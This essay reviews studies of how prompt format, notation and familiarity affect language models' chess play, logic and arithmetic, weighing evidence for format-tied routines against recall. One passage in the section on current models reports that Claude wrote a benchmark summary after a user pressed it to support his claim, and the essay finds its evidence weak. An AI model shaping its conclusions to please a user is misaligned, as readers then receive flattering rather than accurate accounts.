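Having a model reason first and format its answer afterwards separates reasoning from formatting. Translating a problem can be separated from solving it in the same way. The model first translates the problem into the format it handles better, then solves the translation in a new conversation, which must not include the original. A program should check that each translation matches the specification and contains no part of the solution.

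In a hypothetical example, three models each attempt 200 logic problems, written both as formulas and as stories. Each model solves 80 of the story versions, or 40%.

| Number out of 200 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas solved | 160 | 160 | 84 |
| Stories solved directly | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Stories translated correctly | 100 | 190 | 190 |
| Stories solved after translation | 80 | 152 | 80 |

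Model A solves 80% of the formulas but translates only half the stories correctly. Its weakness is in reading the stories, so translation doesn't help. Model C reads the stories well but solves only 42% of the problems even when they are written as formulas, so its weakness is in reasoning about these problems in any format.

Model B can read the stories and can reason about the problems, yet it usually fails when it has to do both at once. We would expect this if the model had a "logic core" that stories activate only weakly, but also if it had a routine that works only on formulas, because translation turns every story into a formula. The translation control can therefore rule out a reading failure, but we still need the internal tests to distinguish these two explanations.

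Translation also gives the model an extra step and perhaps a second chance. Having it rewrite each story as another story and then solve that would be a useful comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran similar controls on GPT-4o-mini, which solved 43.7% of their original problems. Counting a problem as solved if any of six attempts succeeded raised this to 54.8%. The figure was 60.3% with the original and five free paraphrases, and 76.0% with the original and their structured rewrites. Better wording therefore seems to help more than extra attempts. But all three higher figures count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, and a user without the answer couldn't tell whether one had.

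### When models change the format themselves

A model that writes out its reasoning can translate a problem into another format before solving it. For example, it can rewrite `1 -2 3 0` as `x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃` and then work mostly from the new version. A model whose logic routine works in only one of these formats could then do equally well in both. To detect such a routine, an experimenter would have to compare the formats with written reasoning switched off, or at least record which format the reasoning uses.

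Zhao and colleagues saw some evidence of this in their logic tests. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length, often worked directly in DIMACS and confused the signs or the meaning of the clauses. When asked to find values that satisfy every clause, they scored 9 and 10 points lower in DIMACS than in mathematical notation. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 sometimes translated the clauses first, and their accuracy varied less between formats. However, this evidence comes from case studies of different models. A test of one model, told to translate in some runs and not to in others, would be more convincing.

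The same researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on problems in mathematical notation. It improved on larger problems in that notation but hardly at all on DIMACS or the stories. This fits a routine tied to one format. It could also mean that the training made the model less likely to translate, since its responses to DIMACS became longer but were still flawed.

Letting a model choose its format goes back at least to AutoForm, a prompting method from *Beyond Natural Language* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). It adds an instruction to reason in a suitable format other than ordinary language, and the models responded with lists, logical expressions and tables. The paper claims average improvements of 3.3 to 5.7%, but the averages in its main results rise by 4.9 points for GPT-3.5, 4.7 for Gemini Pro and 2.3 for GPT-4.

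More than half of GPT-3.5's gain came from one task, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of possible flips. Its accuracy there rose from 23.1% to 39.4%. Both scores are below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests a problem with something besides reasoning. Perhaps the scoring program missed some answers. AutoForm left the problem unchanged and changed only the reasoning, so it didn't test whether a different input format activates a hidden ability.

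Zhang and colleagues did change the problem, and their results are less encouraging about letting a model choose. GPT-4o decided which problems to rewrite and how, and eight other models then solved them. Accuracy on the rewritten problems fell by 5.6 points on average, whereas choosing rewrites at random raised it by 0.8 points. When GPT-4o also received a guide to which rewrites had helped with which kinds of problem, accuracy rose by an average of 11.0 points on the problems it chose to rewrite, or about two points over the whole test. Llama-3.1-8B gained 31.2 points, and without it the 11.0-point average would be about eight.

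The paper's larger gain, 27.6 points, comes from picking the best version of each problem after seeing which versions the model solved. No kind of rewrite was best throughout. Breaking a problem into smaller steps helped with search and classification, while recasting it as a different type of task lowered accuracy on both by about 24 points. If a single logic component worked best with one format, we would expect the same kind of rewrite to do best more consistently.

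## A worked case: chess notation

kenshin9000_ made the case for a "logic core" with chess, and other experimenters have since measured how much notation and prompt layout affect a model's play. The effects are large. But most of these experiments changed something else along with the notation, such as the model, the amount of information in the prompt or the number of attempts at each move, so the results need some untangling.

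### A completion model that could play

In September 2023, Slatton estimated that the completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess at around 1800 Elo. His prompt imitated the PGN record of a grandmaster game and ended where the model's next move belonged. On the chess site Lichess, the model beat Stockfish level 4, which he estimated at 1700, lost respectably to level 5 (about 2000), and never attempted an illegal move. Another user then had it play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal.

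Unlike the layout in kenshin9000_'s thread, the prompt contained no FEN and no list of legal moves. One reply in Slatton's thread advised leaving out board descriptions and step-by-step reasoning and staying close to "a pure list of moves". The chat models did much worse. Carlini, a casual player, found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could beat him, while GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

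### Acher's 878 games

These early reports rested on few games and different prompts, so Mathieu Acher ran a larger comparison on a budget of $100. Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, had four OpenAI models play 878 games against weakened versions of Stockfish 16 and against a program that picks legal moves at random. The completion models received a PGN record whose header announced a world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi. The chat models tended to answer such a record with explanations, so he told them to play like a top grandmaster and sent each move as a separate message. Against Stockfish, the results were as follows:

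| Model | Input | Games | Games with an illegal output | Points scored | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | One PGN record | 439 | 16% | 32% | 1696 |
| gpt-4 | One message per move | 94 | 32% | 5% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | One message per move | 30 | 93% | 0% | – |

The Elo estimates count every illegal output as a loss. Without those games, they rise to 1743 for the instruct model and 1371 for GPT-4. Acher's overall estimate for the instruct model is 1750 ± 50 at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. At a temperature of 0.8, which makes the choice more random, the rating fell by more than 200 points. GPT-4's rating is much less certain because it scored only 4.5 points in 94 games.

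The instruct model's 16% overstates how often it broke the rules of chess. In 53 of its 70 illegal outputs, it wrote all or part of "1-0", the PGN notation for a win for White. It was nearly always playing Black when it did this, usually in a hopeless position, so these outputs amount to resignations. Most of the others were pawn promotions without the letter for the new piece, or the opening bracket of a comment. Only six outputs were complete moves that broke the rules, out of 23,066 moves.

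Nearly all of GPT-4's illegal outputs were real chess moves that the position didn't allow. It produced illegal outputs 0.66% of the time. At that rate, a player would break the rules at least once in about 27% of 48-move games, the average length here.

The stray comments also make it less likely that OpenAI had secretly connected the instruct model to a chess engine, as one reader of the blog dynomight was ready to bet. An engine wouldn't output the start of a note about clock times in the middle of a game, but a model that continues PGN files might well do so.

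Acher also tried a different header, with invented players at a tournament in Rennes. It made no clear difference (1752 against 1742 at temperature 0), so Carlsen's name wasn't essential. But both headers gave the players ratings above 2600. A header for a game between beginners would have better tested whether the model adjusts its level to the players it is imitating.

The instruct model made only two illegal moves in 73 games that began with ten random moves, which suggests that its legal play didn't depend on familiar openings. Given the same kind of PGN record, the older completion model text-davinci-003 made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, after 12 moves on average. PGN therefore brings out good chess only in a model that already has the ability to play it.

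Acher's results show that GPT-4 played badly when moves arrived as separate messages, but not whether the chat training or the message format caused this. His comparison changed the model and the input format together, and he concedes that OpenAI may have trained the two models on different chess data. He calls the results the first solid evidence that training for chat makes GPT worse at a well-defined problem, but they are less solid than he suggests.

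### Dynomight's tests of the explanations

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested a wider range of models, 13 by the count in *Rauno's Shortform*, against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct seriously challenged Stockfish. OpenAI's models had up to ten attempts at a legal move before the software chose one at random, so the test measured quality of play more than knowledge of the rules.

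Dynomight considered four explanations:

- large base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability;
- OpenAI trained the instruct model on more chess games;
- some model architectures suit chess better than others;
- different kinds of training data compete for room in the model.

Rauno notes that the gap in playing strength between base models and their chat versions was far smaller in other developers' model families. If instruction tuning were the only cause, those base models should have played much better than the chat versions. One reply objected that the base models had received prompts written as instructions, which suit a chat model better. The objection is fair, since Slatton's success came from a prompt that looked like the text the model was meant to continue.

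Dynomight found that open models played "much, much worse" when the prompt ended in "2. " instead of "2.", although the extra space adds no information about the game. This is probably because many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so a prompt that already ends in a space forces the model to continue with tokens that rarely appeared in that position during training.

A week later, Dynomight had a theory that involved both the format and the training data. Under this theory, as Willison (2024) describes it in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, a completion model naturally produces good next moves, but recasting the problem as a conversation makes the results much worse. Dynomight then brought the chat model GPT-4o almost up to the instruct model's level, mainly by changing the prompt in two ways. The new prompt included three examples of a move list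 with a suitable answer, and it had the model repeat the whole list of moves before adding its own, a technique called "regurgitation".

Three examples can't teach a model much chess. If they greatly improve its moves, the model probably already had the ability, and the examples mostly showed it what kind of continuation to produce. Such an improvement is good evidence that an unsuitable format can hide chess ability.

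Repeating the moves adds no information either, but it makes the model's answer resemble a PGN record. It also gives the model more tokens, and therefore more computation, before it chooses a move. To test which matters, one could have the model write the same moves in prose or copy an unrelated text of equal length. If only the PGN version helped, the format would be the better explanation.

### One block of moves or many messages

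In the winter of 2023–24, around the time of OpenAI's disclosure about its chess data, a group of AI safety researchers ran a cleaner test of the chat format. They gave a single model, gpt-3.5-turbo, the same games in two formats. In the block format, one message contained all the moves so far in SAN. In the split format, each move was a separate message, alternating between the user and the model. The researchers stopped recorded games at random points, asked for the next move and counted the illegal answers. For legal moves, they also measured "regret", which is how much worse the resulting position was than the one Stockfish's choice would have produced.

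Before any extra training, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%, depending on the prompt. Some of this variation came from small changes within the block format. Restating the task after the moves helped a lot, while adding sample answers to the instructions made results much worse. The effect of the sample answers contrasts with Dynomight's result, but these samples only showed how to write a move and didn't pair a game with a good answer.

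The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples) separately for each prompt. They made the examples with a method called best-of-N, generating several moves and keeping the best. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between prompts within the block format, but the gap between the block and split formats remained.

Models fine-tuned on different block prompts tended to choose the same moves. Models fine-tuned on the split format matched their choices less often than the original model did when given a block prompt. The researchers concluded that the split format had not activated the same chess behaviour.

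This is probably the best evidence from chess for a routine tied to a format. Both formats contain the same moves in the same order, and the experiment didn't change the underlying model. If the model had a chess component that worked with either format, we would expect a modest amount of training to connect the split format to it.

It is unclear how much harder an odd format makes learning. One commenter on the study said he wouldn't be surprised if an odd format needed many more samples, but would be surprised if it needed a huge amount of data. He also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusted only a small add-on to the model, which may have limited what it could learn. According to a comment on dynomight's blog, a tweet by an OpenAI employee appears to report that 100 examples brought chat GPT-3.5 up to the instruct model's level. The report is second-hand and the format is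 unknown, but if the report is right, the chat model's ability was fairly easy to recover. Measuring performance after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples in each format would settle much of this.

The chat format also seems to have harmed the legality of moves more than their quality. When given PGN, the instruct model made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black, and none of the fine-tuned chat models came close to rates that low. But when the best chat prompts produced legal moves, the researchers couldn't confidently tell whether those moves were better or worse than the instruct model's. If a single component tracked the board, applied the rules and chose the move, it would more likely fail at all three together.

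### What OpenAI disclosed about its chess data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 paper from OpenAI, states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format. According to its appendix on chess puzzles, OpenAI used only games between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison thinks this is probably why only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess at the time of Dynomight's tests.

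The disclosure makes PGN's success much less mysterious. A model that has learned to continue records of competent games should play competently when given the beginning of one. A chat conversation with one move per message looks quite different from those records. The 1800 threshold also means the model had few bad games to imitate, at least in this part of its data.

The threshold doesn't necessarily explain the instruct model's rating of 1750 to 1800. OpenAI's statement is about GPT-4, and we don't know whether the instruct model learned from the same games. The statement also doesn't specify the rating system, and Acher points out that Lichess ratings tend to be higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation. There is also no obvious reason why a model should play at the level of the weakest players in its data.

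OpenAI also didn't say how many games the training data included, what share of the data they made up, or how often positions appeared in FEN. kenshin9000_'s theory was about shares, so the disclosure supports it only in part. We know one format was present, but we can't compare its share with those of other formats. Measuring the effect of format frequency requires experiments in which researchers control the training data.

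Having the games in the training data isn't enough for a model to play well. GPT-4's chat version played at about 1300 in Acher's tests, even though its training data included the PGN files. Other developers' models may have played badly because they saw fewer games, saw weaker ones, or lost access during chat training to what they had learned. To choose between these explanations, we would need the same disclosure from their developers, and preferably a PGN test of each model before and after chat training.

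### SAN, UCI and FEN in two small models

The experiments so far compared different arrangements of SAN moves, but *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* changed the notation itself. It trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the better ones more probable. A separate chess network scored each move by the resulting chance of winning. The standard prompt gave the position in FEN and the legal moves in SAN.

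When the researchers wrote the moves in UCI instead of SAN, the models learned much less. Describing the board in FEN, PGN or both made little difference to the results. Without the list of legal moves, neither model learned anything meaningful.

SAN may be more common in pretraining data, as the researchers guess, and that would explain the gap, but SAN also includes information that UCI leaves out. It marks captures with "x", checks with "+" and checkmates with "#", and the lists of legal moves in the SAN prompts included these marks. One puzzle's list contained `Qg7#`, identifying the move as checkmate, and a trained model chose it. Puzzles are full of captures, checks and mates, so a model could do much better by preferring marked moves, without considering the board. Removing the marks from SAN, or adding them to UCI, would show how much of the gap comes from familiarity.

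Language models can become dependent on such marks. In a post on a personal blog, Prince describes an experiment on ChessGPT, a small model trained on about 16 million PGN games in which every check was marked with a "+". When researchers deleted the "+" from positions with a check, the model had nearly a 40% chance of making an illegal move, even though the check could still be worked out from the moves. The model seems to have learned to identify checks by the mark instead of from the position.

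The two trained models may also have done equally well with FEN and PGN because they couldn't use either board description well. The researchers asked six models, including the base versions of these two, to read a FEN, follow one to five moves and write the resulting FEN. All six scored 0.0%. Writing a full FEN without a single error is a demanding test, but a model that can't use a board description well will gain little from a better one. The trained models solved at most about 25 to 30% of the puzzles, and they may have relied heavily on the list of moves. So the equal results don't show that a stronger model would do equally well with both formats.

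### The effect of supplying legal moves

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, measured the effect of legal moves and board formats in complete games. Their models don't receive the game's history. On each turn, a model can request a picture of the board made of chess symbols, request the legal moves in UCI, or make a move. The researchers varied these arrangements for two models that reason at length before answering, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both on their low reasoning setting. Each model played 30 games per setting against an opponent that moved at random. The scores are percentages of the possible points, with a draw counting as half:

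| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard arrangement | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board drawn in plain letters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board in FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| No legal moves available | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Previous moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |

With only 30 games, each score has a standard error of up to nine points. o4-mini's gain of nearly 22 points from FEN is probably real, as is Grok's loss of 25 points without the list of legal moves. o4-mini's higher score without the list could easily be luck, but it suggests that this model didn't depend on the list.

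FEN may have helped o4-mini for reasons that have little to do with chess. A random opponent almost never wins by checkmate, so models mostly lose points by failing to finish the game or by breaking the rules of the conversation. A model loses if it gives three invalid replies in a row or takes ten turns without making a move. The average reasoning model in the benchmark lost 24.4% of its games through such errors and none by checkmate. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so that o4-mini only had to make a move, it scored 96.7%, about the same as with FEN, even though the board was still in its original form.

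The legal-move list causes a more basic problem for measuring chess ability, because a player who knows nothing about chess can make a legal move by copying one from the list. When the prompt includes the list, making legal moves only shows that the model can copy, so the experimenter should compare the quality of its moves with that of random choices from the same list.

### Equivalent positions in FEN and prose

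A model that works out the position should also evaluate it consistently when the description changes. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this with six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models rated how good each position was for White in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn's value. A program translated each FEN into prose that gave the square of every piece and the remaining FEN fields, so both versions contained the same information. Other tests changed the board in ways that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the colours and the side to move, or changed it by one move. Each set contained 500 items.

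GPT-5.1 was the most consistent, with an average error of 186 centipawns, or nearly two pawns. A single pawn is often the difference between winning and drawing. The average combines the FEN and prose pairs with mirrored boards, swapped colours and pairs of positions one move apart, so we can't attribute all of it to notation. For every model, the error on a pair commonly exceeded 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight or bishop.

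Rotating the board had a much stronger effect. The researchers removed all pawns, since pawns can move in only one direction, and turned the board by 180 degrees. Without pawns, rotation doesn't change a position's value, apart from castling, and Stockfish's evaluations of each pair were nearly equal. Yet each model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly called the rotated position illegal.

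The format was FEN both times, so familiar notation didn't guarantee a sound analysis. The rotated boards look strange, with the white pieces mostly near Black's side, and this may have led the models to treat the positions as faulty. But where the pieces usually stand shouldn't affect a component that reasoned from the rules of chess. The results suggest that the models relied at least partly on familiar arrangements. They don't show how well the models would have played from the same positions, since the models had to give a number rather than a move.

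### The 2023 thread reconsidered

kenshin9000_ was right about something important. Chat models had more chess ability than most of their games suggested, and the layout of the prompt could bring it out. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* made a similar point, and put a correctly prompted ChatGPT at around 1000 Elo. Another experimenter gave ChatGPT the whole move sequence at every turn and reached a rating of 1402 on the site Chess.com after 19 games. Slatton's result a few months after the thread was stronger still. The guess that training data explained the difference also looks good after OpenAI's disclosure.

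GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played long legal games from PGN alone, so a GPT model didn't need the combination of moves, FEN and legal moves to play good chess. Combining FEN with PGN didn't help the two small models either. The full layout may still have helped the chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but nobody in the thread compared it with its parts.

The later figures also make the thread's 17 legal answers in a row less impressive. With the best ordinary block prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo made an illegal move about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would give 17 legal answers in a row about 42% of the time without any list of legal moves.

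The draws against Stockfish 8 would still require more strength than Acher measured in any model. Slatton noticed that the instruct model could often predict how Stockfish would exploit its mistakes, and guessed that "a tiny bit of search" could raise its rating above 2000. The thread's helper program may have supplied some of this analysis.

A fairly cheap experiment could test the layout by giving the same model a few hundred positions with every combination of move history, FEN and legal moves. That makes eight conditions, including one with none of the three as a check on the scoring. Stockfish would rate the moves, with random legal moves as the baseline. If the full layout produced much better moves than any of its parts, kenshin9000_ would have found something that the later studies missed. If the legal-move list made moves legal more often but no better, most of the thread's evidence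 would be weak.

The experiments support some form of format gating or a routine tied to PGN-like records, and the gap that persists after fine-tuning somewhat favours the second. They give no reason to think that the same mechanism handles arithmetic or common sense, so even a positive result would be evidence only about chess.

### How well current models play

Language models have improved in general without becoming equally strong at chess. In 2025, Kolasani and colleagues rated some models against a chess engine. The best of these, OpenAI's o3 on its low reasoning setting, reached 758 Elo on a scale based on Chess.com, which they describe as slightly above the average player there. Against the random opponent, reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, compared with 0.7% for models without reasoning training, and o3 on its medium setting won all 30 of its games.

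*ChessBench* (2026), a summary of an online chess benchmark dated 28 July 2026, reports a highest rating of 1149, for Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview. The best model forfeited up to 8.5% of its games through illegal moves. Weaker frontier models forfeited up to about a third, close to GPT-4's rate in Acher's tests three years earlier. The blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) concludes that language models are "barely at the novice level".

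The benchmark's ratings probably aren't on the same scale as Acher's, since the opponents and prompts differ, but a gap of 600 points is too large to dismiss entirely. If the scales were the same, a player rated 1149 would score only about 3% against the 2023 instruct model. The 2023 model may have done better because its format was much closer to its training data. The ratings don't cover models released since July.

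The explanation in the summary needs more caution than the ratings, because Anthropic's Claude wrote it after jonathan pressed it to support his claim. According to the summary, models play badly because they lose track of the board. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The list helped, but losing track of the board can't explain the 27% of moves that were still illegal, since any move copied from the list would have been legal. The 8% starting rate is also strangely low, given that GPT-4 managed over 99% in 2023. Some of the failures probably come from the way the model had to read the prompt or write its answer. Testing the same model on plain PGN could check this.

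## Telling reasoning from recall and rules of thumb

kenshin9000_ argued that the models must be reasoning, because chess has vastly more possible games than anyone has recorded. The premise is correct. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, cite an estimate of about 10⁴³ legal positions. If a model had a trillion weights and somehow stored one position in each, it would hold only one in every 10³¹ of them.

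No model can have memorised all of chess, but the training text might still have contained the positions in the thread. To find out how soon games reach new positions, Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games in which both sides chose among Stockfish's three best moves. They looked up every position in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players. Coverage was high at first but fell quickly, and new positions appeared after about move nine. Coverage was lowest around move 30, then rose again from about move 49 because the researchers also counted as covered any position with seven or fewer pieces, all of which computers have solved and catalogued. The thread's positions from moves 38 and 41 are therefore very unlikely to have been in the training text, so verbatim recall is a poor explanation for those answers.

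But a new position doesn't require new reasoning. Every chess move follows either a queen's line or a knight's jump, so only 1,792 pairs of starting and ending squares are possible. A model could learn a rule of thumb for each pair, such as "a rook on a1 can go to a4 if a2 and a3 are empty and a4 doesn't hold a piece of its own colour". These rules would give legal moves in a vast number of positions that nobody has ever reached. They would fail mainly when the king is in check or the move would expose it to check, because legality then depends on pieces elsewhere on the board.

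Rules of thumb can also produce decent chess moves in positions the model has never seen. For example, it could capture an undefended piece or choose a move that was good in a similar position. The large number of possible games is therefore good evidence that the model isn't relying on recall, but almost no evidence that it isn't using rules of thumb.

### Positions far from known games

A stronger test uses new positions that are also unlike any in real games. Pleiss and colleagues built three sets of 500 positions. The first contains opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in the database. For the second, they played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any resulting position that was in the database. For the third, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The models received each position in FEN, without the moves that led to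 it or a list of legal moves, and had to give one move in both SAN and UCI.

The percentages of illegal answers were as follows. The figures for the GPT models are based on the UCI answer and those for the other two on the SAN answer, so small differences between the companies' models mean little.

| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
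| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

Claude's last figure is too high because 200 of its 500 answers on random boards hit a length limit. Excluding those answers, the figure is 54.3%, which is still a steep rise.

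Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the rules are identical in every position. Their appendix suggests a narrower reading. The side to move was in check in 54% of the random boards, against 0.4% of the known openings, and positions with a check produced between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves on random boards. For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the illegal-move rate was 21.9% in check and about 0.9% otherwise, so this model applied the ordinary rules of movement almost perfectly on boards that look like no real game.

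In one example, White had to get out of check. GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture with a knight, both ignoring the check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 responded to the check with a legal move, but the move gave up a winning position. Local rules of thumb would produce roughly this pattern. Missed checks don't explain all of the errors, though, since GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves also rose from 32.7% to 51.7% between the second and third sets when neither king was in check.

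Move quality also fell. On random boards, when GPT models without extended reasoning made legal moves, those moves were no better than random legal ones. This is weaker evidence, because unfamiliar positions may also be harder. Random boards contain exposed kings and undefended queens, so a careless move does more damage. Even for Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned without human games, average losses ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three sets. There was no human comparison on these positions either.

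Pleiss and colleagues' conclusion that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation seems too strong. They measure generalisation by dividing the average loss on random boards by the average loss in known openings, and this ratio rose from about 16 to 25 with more reasoning. But GPT-5's loss fell from about 51 to 12 centipawns in the openings and from about 846 to 299 on random boards. The ratio got worse even though the model improved on both, and the absolute gain was larger on the unfamiliar boards. Lichess' *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, which summarises this and two other studies, goes further and treats reasoning as a boost to memory. Better memory for known games can't easily explain why illegal moves on random boards fell from 65% to 12%.

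A drop in performance on unfamiliar positions shows that familiarity helps, but not that the model only recalls. The model could have a sound procedure but misread strange boards, for instance because the tokenizer splits an unusual FEN into unfamiliar tokens. GPT-3.5's results suggest that reading the board correctly matters a great deal. It gave illegal moves for 63% of some of the best-known positions in chess, while the chat model of the same name gave them only about 5% of the time with a good move-list prompt. Pleiss and colleagues did not vary the input format, so their experiment can't separate reliance on recall from trouble reading the board.

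### A familiar problem with a changed rule

Instead of making the position strange, an experimenter can keep the familiar look of a problem and change a rule, so that the familiar answer is wrong. The best-known study of this kind is Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They describe a task as a function

f_w(x)

where x is the problem and w the conditions under which the model has to solve it, such as base 10 for addition. A general procedure can work with a different w. A narrow one has the usual w built in.

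The study covers 11 tasks, including arithmetic, logic, programming, music and chess, and four models of the time, among them GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For arithmetic, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in five bases, with an instruction to think step by step. A separate check asked for the number that comes after a given one, to see whether the model understood the base. These are the percentages it got right:

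| Test | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Addition, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition, 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-3.5 did far worse, with 99.0% in base 10 and 9.8% in base 9.

Some sums have the same written answer in different bases. For example, 44 + 22 is 66 in both base 8 and base 10. About 24% of random two-digit sums have the same written answer in base 9 as in base 10, so a model that ignored the instruction to use base 9 and added in base 10 would still get those right. An early version of Anthropic's Claude scored 0.2% in base 9 without step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that the test left those sums out.

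GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but not add in it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions, such as base 10. How common a base is seems to matter more than how close it is to 10, because the models generally did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11.

With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. There are 5,184 such sums, so the examples can't supply a table of answers. GPT-4 may have taken the method from the working they showed, though it still had to apply that method to new sums. Wu and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap, but the size of the gain suggests that GPT-4 already had much of the ability.

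Performance on logic fell less. When the researchers rewrote the premises of 81 deductions to contradict common sense, GPT-4's correct answers fell from 80 to 67. On the original problems, the models also tended to do better when the correct answer matched what they treated as true in the real world. That match would make no difference to a procedure that worked only from the premises.

The chess task swaps the starting squares of the knights and bishops. The model has to decide whether a short opening is legal, and a separate question checks that it knows where the pieces now stand. For example, after White's e-pawn has moved, the piece on f1 can normally go to e2 because it is a bishop, but in the variant it is a knight and can't. GPT-4 did worse on the variant, as it did across the suite. This task comes close to the test that another user demanded in the 2023 thread, a game with slightly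 different rules. However, a yes-or-no question about an opening doesn't measure playing strength or the ability to follow a long game, and a model can get half the answers right by guessing.

A drop in performance after a rule change shows that some of the original success doesn't transfer to the new rule, but the model may still have a general procedure. Memory of the usual answer may interfere with a procedure that would otherwise work, or the new version may need more steps. For example, base 11 has an extra digit, and a model might do a base-9 sum by converting to base 10 and back.

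Results on later models are mixed. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose premises contradicted what the models had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. The paper reports that the models' written reasoning reverted to the familiar facts. Both models are small, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

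*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found that the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at working out what a program would do after a stated change. But they solved fewer than half of the problems the paper calls "counterfactual", which also require inferring a hidden fact from what the program did before the change. The first result is encouraging and closer to Wu and colleagues' question, which also concerns following a stated change. However, changing a value in a program is easier than overriding a convention as common as base 10. The fairest update would be to rerun the base-9 and swapped-piece tests on a current model, with and without written reasoning.

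### New names and regenerated problems

Another test is to keep the rule and replace the names, for example by writing sums in ten invented symbols or swapping the names of two functions in a Python program. Earlier work that Wu and colleagues cite found that GPT-3 and related models were fragile when names in programs were swapped. A drop in accuracy after such a change shows that the computation depends on particular names. The computation may still be sound once the model has worked out the new names, so the experimenter should first ask the model to translate them directly back into the old ones.

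It also helps to combine new names with a changed rule. If a model fails at base-9 addition in ordinary digits, the digits may be prompting base-10 answers. Invented symbols have no familiar sums attached. If the model does better with the symbols, the digits were probably interfering with a base-9 procedure it has. If it fails with both, it may have no procedure for base 9, or it may be unable to handle the symbols. Testing it on base-10 addition with the same symbols would tell these apart.

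The mildest test changes the names and numbers in known problems but keeps the steps the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by turning 100 school maths problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each. Atta-Duncan's small programs for writing word problems could be used for the same purpose.

A lower score on the new versions than on the published problems suggests that the model had seen the published ones, but only if the difference is larger than chance variation would explain. A model that can solve 90% of such problems will often score from 87% to 93% on a set of 100. Harder arithmetic can also lower the score even if the model recalled nothing, so the new numbers should be similar in size to the published ones.

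A small drop is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the model recalls a share r of the published problems and solves the rest with its true ability a. Its published score is then

O = r + (1 − r)a

If a model scores 95% on the published questions and 90% on fresh versions, r is 0.5, so the model could have recalled half the answers. If the score didn't drop, that would be evidence against verbatim recall but not against rules of thumb, since a shortcut such as "add the numbers when the question says 'altogether'" still works when the numbers change.

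### Do models track the board?

These tests all use the model's answers. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal values, can show whether the model keeps track of the situation it is asked about.

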